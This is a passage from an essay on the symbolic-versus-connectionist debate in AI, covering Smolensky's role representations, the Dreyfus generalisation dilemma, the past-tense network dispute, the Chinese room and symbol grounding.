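The top left unit has an activation of 1.36, of which 1 comes from John as agent and 0.36 from Mary as patient. Reading the grid with the agent pattern gives (1.36, 0.48), which is John plus 0.6 of Mary. Mary is mixed in because the two role patterns overlap. Smolensky proved that for role patterns of equal length, the amount mixed in equals the cosine of the angle between them, here 0.6. Reading the grid with (1, −0.75) instead recovers John's pattern, (1, 0), exactly, because (1, −0.75) gives 1 when multiplied with the agent pattern and 0 when multiplied with the patient pattern. Smolensky proved that every role has such a reading pattern if no role's pattern is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many role units as roles. With more roles than units, the answers get gradually worse, whereas a memory with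 fixed slots can't store any more once its slots are full.

The method can't always distinguish between pairs of sentences stored in the same grid. If a network adds "Ann loves Bill" to a grid that already holds "John loves Mary", the total is identical to that for "John loves Bill" and "Ann loves Mary". Smolensky discussed the same confusion with pairs of letters, and avoided it by defining roles by their neighbours. Here, that would mean using a role such as "lover of Mary".

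He wanted the network to work on the whole pattern at once, weighing many considerations together, without first taking the sentence apart. He did not aim to run ordinary symbolic programs on networks. That might make the programs faster and more tolerant of hardware faults, he wrote, but they would be just as brittle.

### Whether the constituents do any work

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, replied that Smolensky's solution doesn't work. The written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John", so a symbolic process can respond to that word. In the overlapping grid, no separate part stands for John. An analyst may split a unit's value of 1.36 into 1 and 0.36, but someone else could split it into 0.7 and 0.66, and only the total affects the rest of the network. The objection is that constituents that exist only in the analyst's arithmetic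 cannot cause anything, so they cannot explain why the network treats related sentences alike.

Part of the answer is that a later unit multiplies the activations it receives by weights and adds them up, so the weighted sum of two grids added together equals the sum of their separate weighted sums. John-as-agent therefore contributes a definite amount to the input of every later unit, though no single unit represents it. Replacing John with Ann changes that contribution but not Mary's. The split of 1.36 into 1 and 0.36 isn't arbitrary either, because the same patterns for John, Mary and the roles also account for the grids of other sentences, while most other splits would fit only this sentence.

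Smolensky could also accept that the exact causal explanation is in terms of units. He had compared his kind of explanation to the way molecular motion explains the laws of heat, and physicists still use temperature even though every collision involves only molecules. A network also does not have to take a pattern apart to use it correctly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia cites work by Chalmers to support this.

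Fodor and McLaughlin also demanded that systematicity follow from a theory of the mind as a matter of law. Hadley called this appeal to necessity untenable, and Aizawa's unsystematic Turing machine suggests that symbolic theories could not meet the demand either. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reported no known case of a major supporter of the symbolic view conceding the point in print. Fodor (1997) was still objecting in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, now to a version of connectionism in which vectors encode the tree structures of classical symbolic theory.

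Smolensky's construction refutes the claim that distributed patterns cannot have recoverable parts. It offers less support for the view that learning can provide the structure, because Smolensky chose the roles and the multiplication himself. Some connectionists expected networks to find their own representations of sentences. Smolensky replied in 1990 that the available learning methods did not seem powerful enough, and that someone would still have to explain whatever a network found.

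### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), made the engineering argument for learning in a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson." He argued from the history of AI that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first. But as computing gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, namely search and learning, eventually overtake the hand-built ones. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He advised researchers to build in ways of making discoveries rather than the discoveries people have already made.

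That list includes search, which was symbolic AI's own method. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used explicit rules to examine enormous numbers of positions. The lesson therefore counts against hand-supplied knowledge wherever it appears, in the phonetic features of the past-tense network as much as in an expert system's rules. The olympiad results fit Sutton's pattern well, since within a year general models could win medals without an engine that had the rules of geometry built in. The lesson doesn't count against a proof checker, which tests proofs without containing advice on how to find them.

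The bitter lesson is a historical generalisation from fields where general methods have already outperformed built-in knowledge. It gives no date by which they should do so elsewhere, so an engineer with a deadline may be right to build knowledge in. It also leaves open how little a designer can supply. Sutton acknowledged that modern vision networks still use convolution, a human-designed method that applies the same small detector across the whole image. He has since criticised language models for learning from what people wrote rather than from their own experience.

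### Symbols for the problem, networks for the procedure

Griffiths and colleagues proposed in 2025 to settle the dispute by assigning the two sides to different levels of Marr's framework. Symbolic systems such as logic and grammar describe the problem a mind has to solve, at the computational level. Networks describe the procedure that approximately solves it, at the algorithmic level. On this view, logic determines which conclusions follow from a set of premises, but a person can judge an argument without applying rules of logic.

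Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks now show the behaviour that people once took as evidence for symbols in the head. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data, and language models' new sentences are mostly grammatical. Language models also resemble people in judging the validity of an argument less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with common knowledge about the world. A program that applied the rules of logic strictly would not make that mistake, so it would be a worse model of how people reason. Griffiths and colleagues claim only that the traditional evidence no longer shows that the human procedure is symbolic, not that networks match people in coherence, truthfulness or how they learn.

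The proposal supports the connectionists on most of the disputed points, although it sounds like a compromise. The written rule for XOR and the network that computes it already agree at the computational level, and few connectionists would object to describing a problem in symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about the procedure, and it could still turn out to be right because, as Griffiths and colleagues allow, a network might produce these behaviours by implementing a symbol system internally.

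### How much the training data supplied

Griffiths and colleagues concede that modern networks produce these human-like abilities only when trained on data generated by symbolic systems, which they say include ordinary language. Developers also use symbolic verifiers to check a model's reasoning during later stages of training.

The concession barely weakens the claim about procedure. A network that learns from orderly data need not contain the rules that made the data orderly, just as someone who learns arithmetic from a textbook need not have a textbook in their head. Orderly data are also not enough by themselves to make a network generalise systematically. Griffiths and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on perfectly systematic data failed to do so, though practice on many related tasks has helped.

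It is also unclear how much of the training data came from symbolic systems. A compiler enforces the grammar of a programming language exactly, but people wrote most of the ordinary text. If human minds work more like networks, as Griffiths and colleagues suspect, then much of the training text came from networks of a kind, and a grammar describes it only approximately.

The concession is far more damaging to the idea that learning finds structure unaided. A language model is trained on text in which people have already divided the world into nouns and verbs, causes and effects, premises and conclusions. It may combine these in ways nobody planned, but it did not have to invent them. Children also grow up surrounded by language, which makes the comparison fairer, but they learn from an estimated 10 million to 100 million words, while language models use trillions. Humans must also at some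 point have developed language and arithmetic without examples to copy, and training a network on the results does not show that a network could do the same.

Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether extensive experience with symbolic systems is necessary. Networks trained on child-sized amounts of language and on video from head-mounted cameras do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. But they had much less data as well as different data, so we can't tell whether the amount or the kind of data explains their failure. A better test would be to train similar networks on equal amounts of data and vary only how much of it comes from language, mathematics and code.

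## The case that networks generalise on their designers' terms

Whether computers can do more than people tell them to is an old question, and asking how much the training data supplied is a recent version of it. A trained network seems more likely than a written program to go beyond its makers' ideas, because nobody tells it which weights to have. But the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that those ideas still matter whenever the network meets a case outside its training.

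### Whether machines do only what they are told

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Later writers turned this into the "Lovelace objection", that computers can do *only* what their programmers tell them. *The Lovelace Effect* (Natale and Henrickson, 2022) reports that some scholars think she never made that objection. She was writing about one machine, and had just warned readers against overrating it at first and then underrating it in disappointment. She also noted that the engine could solve a formula nobody had yet worked out, as long as someone knew which operations to perform.

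Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been too hasty in working out what to expect. He thought his opponents were assuming that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. But surprise is weak evidence that a machine has originated something, because it depends on what the observer failed to work out. Turing expected critics to say that any creativity lay in his own reaction.

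Turing's proposal for a "child machine" is a better reply. He suggested building something simple, like a new notebook with many blank sheets, and educating it instead of programming an adult mind. He thought the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the pupil, and that this made it strange to insist that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Still, the experimenter would have plenty of influence, designing the child machine, teaching it, judging the result and trying another design if it learned badly. Turing compared the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

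Symbolic programs had also begun to produce results that their programmers hadn't thought of. Good (1962) wrote that the cliché about computers doing only what they are programmed to do was becoming less convincing. He described a program that proved the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with itself, taking the corners in the opposite order. Good counted this among the proofs that were better than any the programmers would have found. Minsky, in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, pointed out that a programmer can tell a problem-solving program what kinds of thing to try without knowing which will work. The programmer must still supply advice about when one state of the problem is better than another, or the program will search at random.

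Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a draughts program that learned to play better than he did. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, cited such programs as evidence that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and warned that they may develop strategies faster than their programmers can understand them. He wrote that if the rules for victory in a war game didn't match what a country really wanted, a machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Later that year, Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from them by rules the programmer had specified.

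Samuel and Wiener were partly talking about different things. Samuel was right that he had supplied the goal, the rules of draughts and a list of features for judging a position. But the program learned how much weight to give each feature, and Samuel couldn't have written those weights down himself. The danger Wiener described also doesn't require a machine to have a will of its own, since the machine in his war game pursues exactly the goal people gave it.

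Samuel's principle works best for calculation, where the answer follows from the premises even if nobody has yet worked it out. But when a system learns from examples, the examples do not logically determine the answer for a new case. Something else must, and the Dreyfus brothers asked where it comes from.

### The Dreyfus dilemma

A network generalises if it treats new inputs the same way as earlier inputs of the same type. Dreyfus and Dreyfus asked in 1988 what makes two inputs the same type. The designer has a definition in mind and counts the training as a success if the network's answers agree with it. When the network gives an unexpected answer, we can say that it failed to generalise or, just as well, that it was using a different definition all along. Next-number puzzles have the same ambiguity. After 1, 2, 4, someone who is doubling will write 8, and someone who is adding one, then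 two, then three will write 7.

A designer can restrict the network's hypothesis space to generalisations that seem reasonable. Enough examples will then eliminate all but one of them. The Dreyfus brothers accepted that this works for toy problems. In ordinary life, though, much of intelligence is generalising in ways that suit the context, and the designer has already ruled out some of those ways. In their view, such a network shows only the intelligence its designer built in for one context and lacks the common sense to adapt to others.

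The alternative is to leave the network free to associate inputs and outputs in any way. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) argued in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* that even tens of thousands of training cases would then be too few to determine all of the network's adjustable weights. Two networks that started from different weights or encoded their inputs differently could agree on every training case and differ completely on new ones, so there would be little reason to trust either. The brothers complained that the few reported successes came from training many networks and publicising the one that did best on some extra test cases.

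The brothers also listed what designers choose: the features that describe inputs and outputs, the patterns of activity that represent those features, the training cases, the learning rule and the starting weights. They said these choices together determine the trained network's weights.

These choices determine the weights in the sense that anyone who repeated them exactly would get the same network, but it doesn't follow that the designers know or intend the result. The dilemma depends on the stronger claim that designers who restrict a network thereby supply its intelligence. Whether they do depends on how many rules the restriction leaves in the hypothesis space. If it leaves only a few, most of what the network will learn is settled before training starts, but if it leaves an astronomical number, far more depends on the data.

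### The tank story

The 1992 paper illustrates the danger of unrestricted generalisation with what the brothers call a legend. The army trained an early network to recognise tanks in a wood, using photographs with and without them. The network succeeded on held-back photographs from both sets but failed on photographs taken later. Eventually someone noticed that the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one. The network had learned to distinguish a wood with shadows from a wood without them.

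There is no good evidence that this happened. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story, which disagree about the details, and found no report of the experiment itself. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later claimed that the story came from a suggestion he made about half a century earlier, at a talk in Los Angeles where someone described training a network to detect tanks. He recalled standing up and saying that one picture was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim.

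A network could make this mistake even if the tank story is false, and researchers have since documented similar ones. The story also shows why the test of success is part of the designer's framing. The held-back photographs were taken in the same weather as the training photographs, so the trainers couldn't use them to tell which difference the network was using. Nothing in either set made tanks a better answer than shadows, and the trainers preferred tanks because they knew what the army wanted.

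### Bodies, needs and culture

People usually agree about which similarities matter. In 1988 the Dreyfus brothers asked why, and suggested that a network might need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain to generalise as people do. To learn from its own experience which responses are appropriate, it would also need human desires and emotions, and a body that can move and be hurt as ours can. They thought that even goals come from belonging to a culture.

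Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, described three ways in which human embodiment narrows the possible generalisations:

- The structure of the brain limits how people can respond to an input.
- The body affects what people meet and in what order, so a child learns early and often about things within reach.
- People count responses as similar if those responses lead to similar satisfactions.

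In reinforcement learning, the researcher defines success. Dreyfus thought a network without a body faced "overwhelming" odds against learning to notice what people find relevant or obvious.

Gracilla (1993), in *Two Approaches to Artificial Intelligence*, objected that this seems to imply that only humans can be intelligent. The brothers could answer that they were explaining what it takes to share *our* sense of a reasonable generalisation, and that another kind of creature might be intelligent in its own way. If so, a network that generalises strangely could still be intelligent, and the second half of the dilemma shows only that people would find such a network hard to use and trust.

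Dreyfus's account also weakens the first half. If the structure of the brain limits how people can generalise, a restricted hypothesis space can't by itself rule out common sense. A defender might say that evolution has no designer and shaped the brain over many contexts. That is a good reason to want restrictions that suit many contexts, but it doesn't explain why people could never choose them for a machine.

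Large language models are strong evidence against the prediction about bodies. They have no bodies or physical needs, yet they often pick out what a person would find relevant in a question, and they share some human errors in judging arguments. They better support the brothers' remarks about culture. People with bodies and needs wrote the training text, which reflects their sense of which things are alike, and a network can apparently acquire much of that sense from the text.

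In 1992 the brothers had suggested a different way to make networks generalise as people do. Human experts in a field tend to agree even though each has seen different cases, and the brothers thought this was because their teachers had started them with similar rules. A network might likewise start with a beginner's concepts and then learn from experience. The brothers saw no theoretical reason why networks couldn't succeed in a field like chess, where bodily needs hardly matter, and networks that learned chess by playing against themselves later did. But starting with taught concepts would give designers more influence over how the network generalises, so anyone who takes this approach accepts the first half of the dilemma.

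Eponon and colleagues argue that designers also influence a system through the theories they borrow. In their view, reinforcement learning inherited a neglect of internal structure from behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied only observable stimuli and responses. This may be true of the theory of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that trained systems lack internal structure, because leaving that structure unspecified doesn't prevent it from forming.

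### What the data leave open

The logical problem behind the dilemma doesn't depend on bodies or on neural networks. Suppose a learner has three inputs, each 0 or 1. These have eight combinations, compared with four in XOR, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for assigning an output of 0 or 1.

A trainer now gives the answers to five combinations. For (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) the answer is 0, and for (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) it is 1. Each answer eliminates half of the remaining rules, which leaves eight. This table lists all eight, with their answers to the three combinations the learner hasn't seen.

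| Rule: answer 1 when... | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C are both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A is 1, and so is B or C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A is 1, and either C is 1 or B is 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C is 1, and so is A or B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At least two inputs are 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A is 1 and B is 0, or B and C are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A is 1, or B and C are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

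In every column, four rules output 0 and four output 1. A learner that treats all the surviving rules equally has no basis for choosing one answer over the other. Further examples don't help, because they settle only the cases they contain and leave the rest evenly split.

Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner with no bias can't generalise beyond its training examples. He wanted researchers to make the bias explicit. It could come, for instance, from knowledge of the subject or from a preference for simple rules.

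David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem shows that all learners do equally well on cases outside their training if we average over all possible rules and give each rule the same weight. In the table, any set of three guesses gets an average of one and a half right across the eight rules. On this average, a learner that chose the most convoluted rule would do as well as one that chose the most natural.

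Ruling out some rules in advance may not determine how a network generalises. A single threshold unit can compute all eight rules in the table except the seventh, in which the value of B decides whether A or C matters. For the input (0, 1, 1), three of the remaining rules give 1 and four give 0. The training procedure therefore determines the unit's output by favouring some permitted rules over others. The Dreyfus brothers discussed designers who forbid some generalisations and networks that are open to all of them, but not networks that can learn almost any rule and yet learn some much more readily than others.

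### A preference for simple rules

An obvious preference is for the simplest rule that fits. In the table this is "A is 1", the only rule that uses a single input. If many kinds of problem have fairly simple solutions, this preference could work for all of them, and the designer wouldn't need to know the answers in advance.

This reply is that the no-free-lunch theorem is true, but it averages over all possible rules, and that average doesn't describe the problems we actually face. When there are many inputs, almost all possible rules are patternless, and the shortest description of such a rule is roughly a list of all its answers. Nobody could learn these rules from a sample, and people rarely want to. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues make this argument in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). They found that networks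 designed for images could also exploit regularities in unrelated data, and that language models tended to produce simple sequences even before training.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured such a preference more directly in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2019). They repeatedly gave random weights to a small network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1. Seven inputs allow 2¹²⁸ rules, so if all were equally likely, the same rule would almost never turn up twice. Some rules turned up many times, and these were mostly simple. The network could represent a vast number of rules, but far more settings of its weights produced the simple ones.

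Large networks don't seem to owe their success to a narrow hypothesis space. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned the labels perfectly, although they could only do so by memorising them. Networks of the same design generalised well when trained on the correct labels. The architecture therefore allowed both memorisation and generalisation, and which one occurred depended on the data and on whatever the training favoured.

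Networks' preference for simplicity is a good answer to the claim that a network has only the intelligence its designer built in for one context. The preference results from the architecture and training method, which designers choose, but nobody has to tailor it to cats or verbs.

A bias towards simplicity is a much weaker answer to the worry about strange similarities, because simplicity depends partly on how people encode the inputs. The eight combinations of A, B and C could be encoded, with no loss of information, as one input that gives the majority value and two that show which of A, B and C, if any, disagrees with the other two. "At least two inputs are 1" would then be the simplest rule, since the learner can read it from one input, while "A is 1" requires all three. A learner with the same bias would therefore give a different answer to (1, 0, 0). Even with an encoding that everyone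 accepts, the simplest rule may be the wrong one, since the difference between a bright picture and a dim one is much simpler than the difference between a tank and a tree.

### Learning the past tense

Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 past-tense network is a good test of these arguments because critics examined its designers' choices in detail. Its task was to turn the sound of a verb, such as "come", into the sound of its past tense.

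The designers had to represent words of different lengths on a fixed set of units. They broke each word into overlapping groups of three sounds, called Wickelphones after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren. With # marking the edge of a word, "came" becomes #-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-#. There are too many possible groups to give each its own unit, so they used 460 units that stood for combinations of phonetic features within the groups. Another 460 units represented the past tense. Every input unit connected to every output unit, which made 211,600 adjustable weights.

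Training began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten rounds, the designers added 410 more, of which 334 were regular, and trained the network for another 190 rounds. Its performance on the irregular verbs began to dip, as children's does, as soon as the new verbs were added. The designers then tested it on 86 less common verbs. For the regular ones, it got about nine-tenths of the output features right, though no one had given it the rule.

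In their 1988 critique, *On Language and Connectionism*, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued that the dip came from the training schedule. The share of regular verbs had jumped from 20% to about 80% just before the errors appeared. The designers justified this change by pointing to the rapid growth of children's vocabularies. Pinker and Prince replied that records of children's speech showed no comparable jump in the share of regular verbs when the errors began.

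They also argued that the encoding was wrong for language. The network received only sounds, so it had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, although people say "rang" and "wrung". In Oykangand, an Australian language, "algal" and "algalgal" are different words, but they contain the same set of Wickelphones, so the network couldn't tell them apart. It could have learned to reverse the sounds of every word just as easily, though no human language forms a tense that way. Scoring by features also hid bad mistakes. The network failed to produce a clean past tense for about a third of the new regular verbs, and it turned "mail" into "membled".

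These criticisms support both halves of the Dreyfus dilemma. The encoding ruled out distinctions that every English speaker makes, such as the one between "ring" and "wring", and training could not have restored them. It also allowed generalisations that no speaker would make. In another 1988 critique, Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever argued that the encoding implicitly included linguistic knowledge, which accounted for much of the network's success. If so, the network hadn't discovered the structure of the past tense from sounds alone.

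Connectionists responded by changing the choices that the critics had blamed. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman reported in 1991 that networks with hidden units could learn some verbs, lose them and learn them again while the training set stayed the same. The verbs came from an artificial language, and the losses affected particular verbs at different times. Some relapse could therefore occur without a sudden change of vocabulary, but this doesn't justify the original explanation of the 1986 result, because in that case the designers changed the vocabulary and performance dropped immediately.

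Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell returned to the dispute in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018). Their networks read and wrote words one sound at a time, so they didn't need Wickelphones and could distinguish "algal" from "algalgal". They learned the regular and irregular verbs in their training set almost perfectly and handled new regular verbs well. Many of Pinker and Prince's criticisms were therefore correct only about the network they had examined. The designers still influenced what the networks learned, since someone had paired each verb with its past tense and trained the networks to turn one into the other. A language model gets less guidance, because its training text isn't sorted into verb pairs.

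Kirov and Cotterell also reported that their networks treated invented verbs much as people do, even though such verbs have no correct answer to copy. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater checked this in *Are We There Yet?* (2019) by training the same network many times from different random starting weights. The match with people's answers varied from run to run. Even when the researchers combined the runs, treating each as a different speaker, the networks matched people less closely than an older model built from explicit rules did. The networks had learned the verbs they were taught, but the designers' choices and the training data did not determine how they would treat unfamiliar ones.

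## The objection that a network is only a simulation

The networks in the past-tense dispute were programs running on ordinary digital computers, and so are today's language models. Some critics conclude that a network is "only a simulation". This can mean that the network is really a symbol system, because a digital computer only applies explicit rules to discrete tokens. Or it can mean that a computer at best imitates what a brain does, and that imitating a process does not reproduce its effects. A critic can accept either claim and reject the other.

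### Running a network one step at a time

The philosopher John Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), defended versions of both claims. He started from the Chinese room, a thought experiment he first published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions. He matches symbols by their shapes, following the rule book, and hands back answers as good as a native speaker's without learning what any symbol means. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

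Searle also put the argument more formally. He argued that programs consist of syntax, or rules for manipulating symbols, while minds have semantics, or contents that are about things. Syntax alone is not sufficient for semantics, so a program alone is not sufficient for a mind. He was arguing against "strong AI", the view that anything running the right program must have a mind. He accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines, and he left open whether a silicon machine could think.

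Networks seemed to avoid the Chinese room argument, because many units work at once and no single unit applies a rule to a Chinese symbol. Searle replied that a serial machine, which takes one step at a time, can compute any function that a parallel machine can. In the XOR network, for example, someone with a pencil can work out the "any" unit, then the "both" unit, then subtract, and get the same answers as a circuit that computes both units at once. The man in the room could do the same for a much larger network and still not understand Chinese.

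Searle's claim that a serial machine can compute whatever a network computes has a mathematical exception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Siegelmann and Sontag showed in 1994 that a Turing machine cannot simulate some networks whose weights are real numbers. But those weights need unlimited precision, and the networks people run store each weight in a fixed number of digits. Searle's claim holds for these networks, though a serial machine may take far longer.

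### Whether the computation is about words

In *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, Chalmers (1992) accepted that symbolic and connectionist machines are both universal, so each can do whatever the other can. But he argued that running on a computer therefore doesn't turn a network into a symbolic model, just as running on a network wouldn't turn a symbolic program into a connectionist one. He proposed to distinguish the two approaches by whether the items the system computes on are also the items that carry meaning.

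In a symbolic program, the tokens that the rules operate on are the same tokens that represent things. For example, a program might use the token ELEPHANT to stand for elephants and apply a rule to that token, such as "if something is an elephant, it is grey."

Suppose a language model is processing the word "elephant", which it has converted into a long list of numbers. The processor takes one of them, say 0.5, multiplies it by a weight of −0.3 and adds the result, −0.15, to a running total. It follows an explicit rule, and its tokens stand for numbers. But the rule is not about elephants, and the processor would do the same multiplication for a weather forecast. If anything in the model stands for elephants, it is probably a pattern across many such numbers. Running on a symbol system for arithmetic therefore doesn't make the model a symbol system for elephants.

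One might object that ELEPHANT is also a pattern, since the computer stores it as a string of bits. Chalmers answered that the computer always moves those bits as a block, and that any other string would work equally well as a label. In a distributed representation, each unit has its own effect on what happens next.

By this criterion, the hand-built XOR network is symbolic, even though it is a neural network, because each of its hidden units has its own meaning. The network with eight inputs and three hidden units is a better candidate for the non-symbolic category, because it learned a distributed representation. A language model is mixed, because it reads and writes discrete tokens but does arithmetic on patterns in between.

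Chalmers added that a network is symbolic if someone can completely redescribe its workings as operations on meaningful symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn had raised this possibility, and whether it holds for a particular network depends on what training has produced in it.

Chalmers also thought his distinction protected networks from the Chinese room. Neurons follow the laws of physics without regard to meaning, yet brains have thoughts, so a system that follows such rules can have meaning. He suggested a narrower principle, that manipulating basic tokens does not give *those tokens* meaning. This counts against meaning in a symbolic program's token ELEPHANT, but not in a network's patterns, whose internal structure can reflect what they represent. Swapping the patterns for "elephant" and "dog" in a trained network would make it malfunction, whereas a programmer can relabel the tokens in a symbolic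 program without affecting how it works.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. We could also swap the roles of a network's hidden units, moving their connections with them, and the network would compute the same function with different patterns. The patterns must keep the same relations to one another and to the rest of the network, but Chalmers allowed that symbolic tokens might get their meaning from such relations too. He admitted that it remains a mystery how meaning could emerge from meaningless steps, in brains as much as in computers.

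### The Chinese gym

Searle adapted his Chinese room thought experiment to networks by imagining a hall full of men who speak only English. Each man does the work of a unit or a connection, and together they produce correct answers to Chinese questions. None of them understands Chinese, and Searle concluded that the whole system has no way to learn what the words mean.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in the same issue of *Scientific American* with *Could a Machine Think?*, pointing out that no neuron understands English either, although a whole brain can. They also thought the word "gym" was misleading, because a brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with an average of at least 10³ connections each. One person per connection would mean 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. If someone did assemble such a system with all the brain's pathways, the Churchlands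 would presume that it could think, though they wouldn't guarantee it.

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Jack Copeland found two bad inferences in Searle's argument. The first was that the gym as a whole doesn't understand Chinese because none of its players do. Copeland compared this to concluding that a company has no foreign customers because its cleaner has never sold anything abroad. The second came from Searle's defence of his original room argument, in which he said he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him. Copeland answered that this assumes no part of a person can do what the person can't. He imagined researchers imprinting a theorem-proving program on a small patch of a captive's brain, so that the patch could prove theorems the captive didn't understand.

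Searle then infers that because the gym understands nothing, the network it simulates understands nothing either. But he had insisted that a simulation can lack what the original has, as a simulated storm leaves everyone dry. By the same reasoning, a gym that understands nothing could simulate a network that understands Chinese.

Copeland allowed one exception, which gives Searle a better argument. An exact simulation of a computation is that computation, so anyone who thinks understanding consists in computation must say that a gym that simulated a network exactly would understand whatever the network understands. Searle can ask whether they really believe this. But most people's sense that a gym couldn't understand comes from picturing a few hundred men in a hall, and it is a poor guide to a crowd larger than humanity following instructions without error.

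### Simulated digestion and simulated arithmetic

Searle saw no reason to expect a computer simulation of thinking to think, since nobody expects a simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza.

Calculation is a counterexample to the general rule. Suppose a laptop runs a program that imitates a pocket calculator, down to the states of its circuits. If we enter 12 × 12, it displays 144, which is as good an answer as the original calculator's. The simulated stomach, by contrast, produces only a description of a digested pizza. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers later proposed that a simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised to affect one another. Digestion also depends on what the parts are made of and what goes into them.

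Searle would not have readily accepted the example. He wrote that the difference between simulation and duplication matters as much for thinking about arithmetic as for feeling angst. The philosopher Fred Dretske similarly held that adding machines don't add, because people use them to add. Both replies are about whether the machine thinks about numbers, and 144 is the right answer either way. For the same reason, a simulated mathematician's proof is still a proof if every step is valid, and a skill learned in a simulated environment may work outside it.

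A simulated calculator really does calculate, but this doesn't show that a simulation of understanding would understand. Searle's opponents think that understanding depends on organisation, as calculation does, while he thought it depends on biological causes, as digestion does. Neither comparison can settle the dispute, because using either one assumes an answer to what understanding depends on.

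### Whether brain-like hardware would help

Engineers can also build circuits that behave somewhat like neurons, instead of programming a computer to calculate what neurons would do. Churchland and Churchland described an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea built by Carver Mead's group at the California Institute of Technology. Both were analog, meaning they worked with continuously varying signals. The circuits followed the anatomy of a cat's retina and a barn owl's inner ear, and they responded to actual light and sound in real time.

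New hardware changes nothing by Chalmers's criterion, because either kind of machine can run either kind of system. It might matter to Searle, because a chip that runs no program falls outside the Chinese room argument, and he accepted that an artificial brain would think if it had the relevant causal powers of a real one. But he never said exactly which powers those are. He mentioned details such as the peptide that helps cause thirst, but an engineer could not tell from these when a chip had copied enough of the brain.

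In 1980 Zenon Pylyshyn, Fodor's co-author, challenged Searle's view by imagining surgeons who replace a person's brain cells one by one with chips that respond to every input just as the cells did. The person would go on talking as before. If Searle is right about programmed chips, at some point the words would stop meaning anything to the speaker, and no listener could tell when. By the same reasoning, moving a network from an ordinary computer to brain-like hardware that responds identically could make it faster or cheaper to run, but wouldn't let it solve any new problem.

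### Symbol grounding

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) turned Searle's argument into a problem for engineers by asking how a system's symbols could have meaning for the system itself, not only for the people who interpret them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers sometimes do, but a person learning a first language this way would only ever go from one meaningless symbol to another.

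Harnad regarded networks as part of the solution. A network would learn to detect the sensory features that distinguish horses from donkeys and other animals, and the system would attach the word "horse" to whatever the network picked out. Once the system had grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way, it could learn "zebra" from a verbal description.

A language model trained only on text lacks this connection to the senses, so its words seem to be defined only by other words, as in a dictionary. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Coelho Mollo and Millière, named this new version of the grounding problem after vectors, which are lists of numbers. They distinguish several kinds of grounding, as *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains. Relational grounding concerns how words or internal states relate to one another, and text provides many such relations. Sensorimotor grounding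 comes from perceiving and acting. Referential grounding connects an internal state to the thing it is about.

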